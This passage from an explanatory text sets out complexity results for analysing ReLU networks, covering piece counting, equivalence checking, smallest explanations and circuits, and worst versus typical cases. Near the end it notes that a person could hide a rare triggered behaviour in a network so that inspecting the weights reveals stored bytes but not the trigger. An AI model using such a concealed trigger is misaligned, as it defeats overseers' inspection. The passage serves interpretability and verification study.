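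With two or more hidden layers, even the question of whether there is more than one piece is NP-hard for the four definitions based on the function. Stargalla and colleagues built a network from a formula in such a way that the output is zero everywhere if the formula has no solution. If it has one, a small bump rises around the corresponding corner of the cube of inputs. Deciding whether the function is completely flat therefore decides whether the formula has a solution. (For the two definitions based on activation patterns, the question remains trivial, because there is more than one pattern whenever some first-layer neuron has a nonzero weight.)

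Estimating the number of pieces is no easier. A network with three hidden layers and n inputs can be built so that every solution of the formula produces exactly 2ⁿ pieces. The network then has 1 piece if the formula has no solutions and at least 2ⁿ + 1 otherwise, so even a very rough estimate would show whether the formula has a solution.

Their construction also settles how hard it is to compare two networks. Subtracting one network's output from the other's gives a third network, and the first two compute the same function if the third is zero everywhere.

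| Question | One hidden layer | Two or more hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Can the output meet a given condition? | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Does the function have more than one flat piece? | quick | NP-hard |
| Do two networks compute the same function? | quick | coNP-complete |
| How many flat pieces are there? | #P-hard | hard even to estimate |

("coNP-complete" is the counterpart of NP-complete for problems where a "no" answer can be checked quickly.) The third row matters most for interpretability. Suppose an investigator proposes a small ReLU network as an explanation and wants to be sure that it agrees with the original on every input. For networks with two or more hidden layers, we can't expect any method to check this quickly in all cases.

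### Smallest reasons and smallest circuits

The gates also show why it can be hard to find the shortest explanation of a decision. Take a network with one hidden layer that answers "yes" when a formula is true:

y = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b) − ReLU(a − c − d)

On binary inputs, y is 1 if both brackets hold and at most 0 otherwise. Suppose the network answers "no" for some input, and we want the smallest set of input values that guarantees this answer, whatever the other values are. This set is empty exactly when the formula has no solution, because then the network always answers "no". A quick method for finding smallest sets would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly. We could find such a set by inspection for the credit network because only two or three inputs mattered, but for tables with dozens of columns the number of candidate sets is enormous.

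Finding the smallest perfect circuit is also NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer, when the neurons outside the circuit are set to zero. A hidden neuron that is always on can supply the 1 in the expression for y. Removing every hidden neuron then gives y = 0, so the answer is always "no". This empty circuit has no errors exactly when the formula has no solution, so finding the smallest perfect circuit would also tell us whether the formula has one. Méloux and colleagues could test every circuit in their XOR network only because it had six hidden neurons and four possible inputs.

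### Worst case and typical case

These theorems concern the hardest networks of each size, so they don't show that any particular network is hard to analyse. That includes Jane Street's network, because nobody has proved that MD5 is hard to reverse. The networks in the proofs were built to encode difficult formulas, and there is no obvious reason why training on data about flowers or loan applications would produce anything like them. Qi and colleagues also note that trained networks tend to have far fewer regions than their design allows.

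The aircraft networks suggest that verification in practice can take far less work than the worst case. Across the ten kinds of property that Katz and colleagues tested, Reluplex split an average of at most 69 of the 300 neurons into cases at the same time. The choice of method also mattered a great deal. On eight easy questions about these networks, a leading commercial solver answered three within seconds and reached the four-hour time limit on each of the other five. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

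But typical cases aren't always easy. One of the ten properties applied to all 45 networks, and Reluplex proved it for 41 and ran out of time on four. All 45 were trained networks of the same size and design, and nothing in their description shows in advance which four would be difficult. Somebody may also make a network hard to analyse on purpose. Jane Street's designers did so for fun, but a person who wanted to hide a rare behaviour could use the same equality test, and anyone searching the weights would find the stored bytes but not the trigger.

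Unless satisfiability has a quick solution, the theorems rule out any method that answers such questions quickly and exactly for every ReLU network. A verifier gives exact answers but may take too long, and sampling, though quick, can miss a rare input. A method can still be both quick and exact for a restricted class, such as networks with few neurons or, for some questions, a single hidden layer. Whether training leaves large networks regular enough for such a method is an open question that complexity theory alone can't settle.
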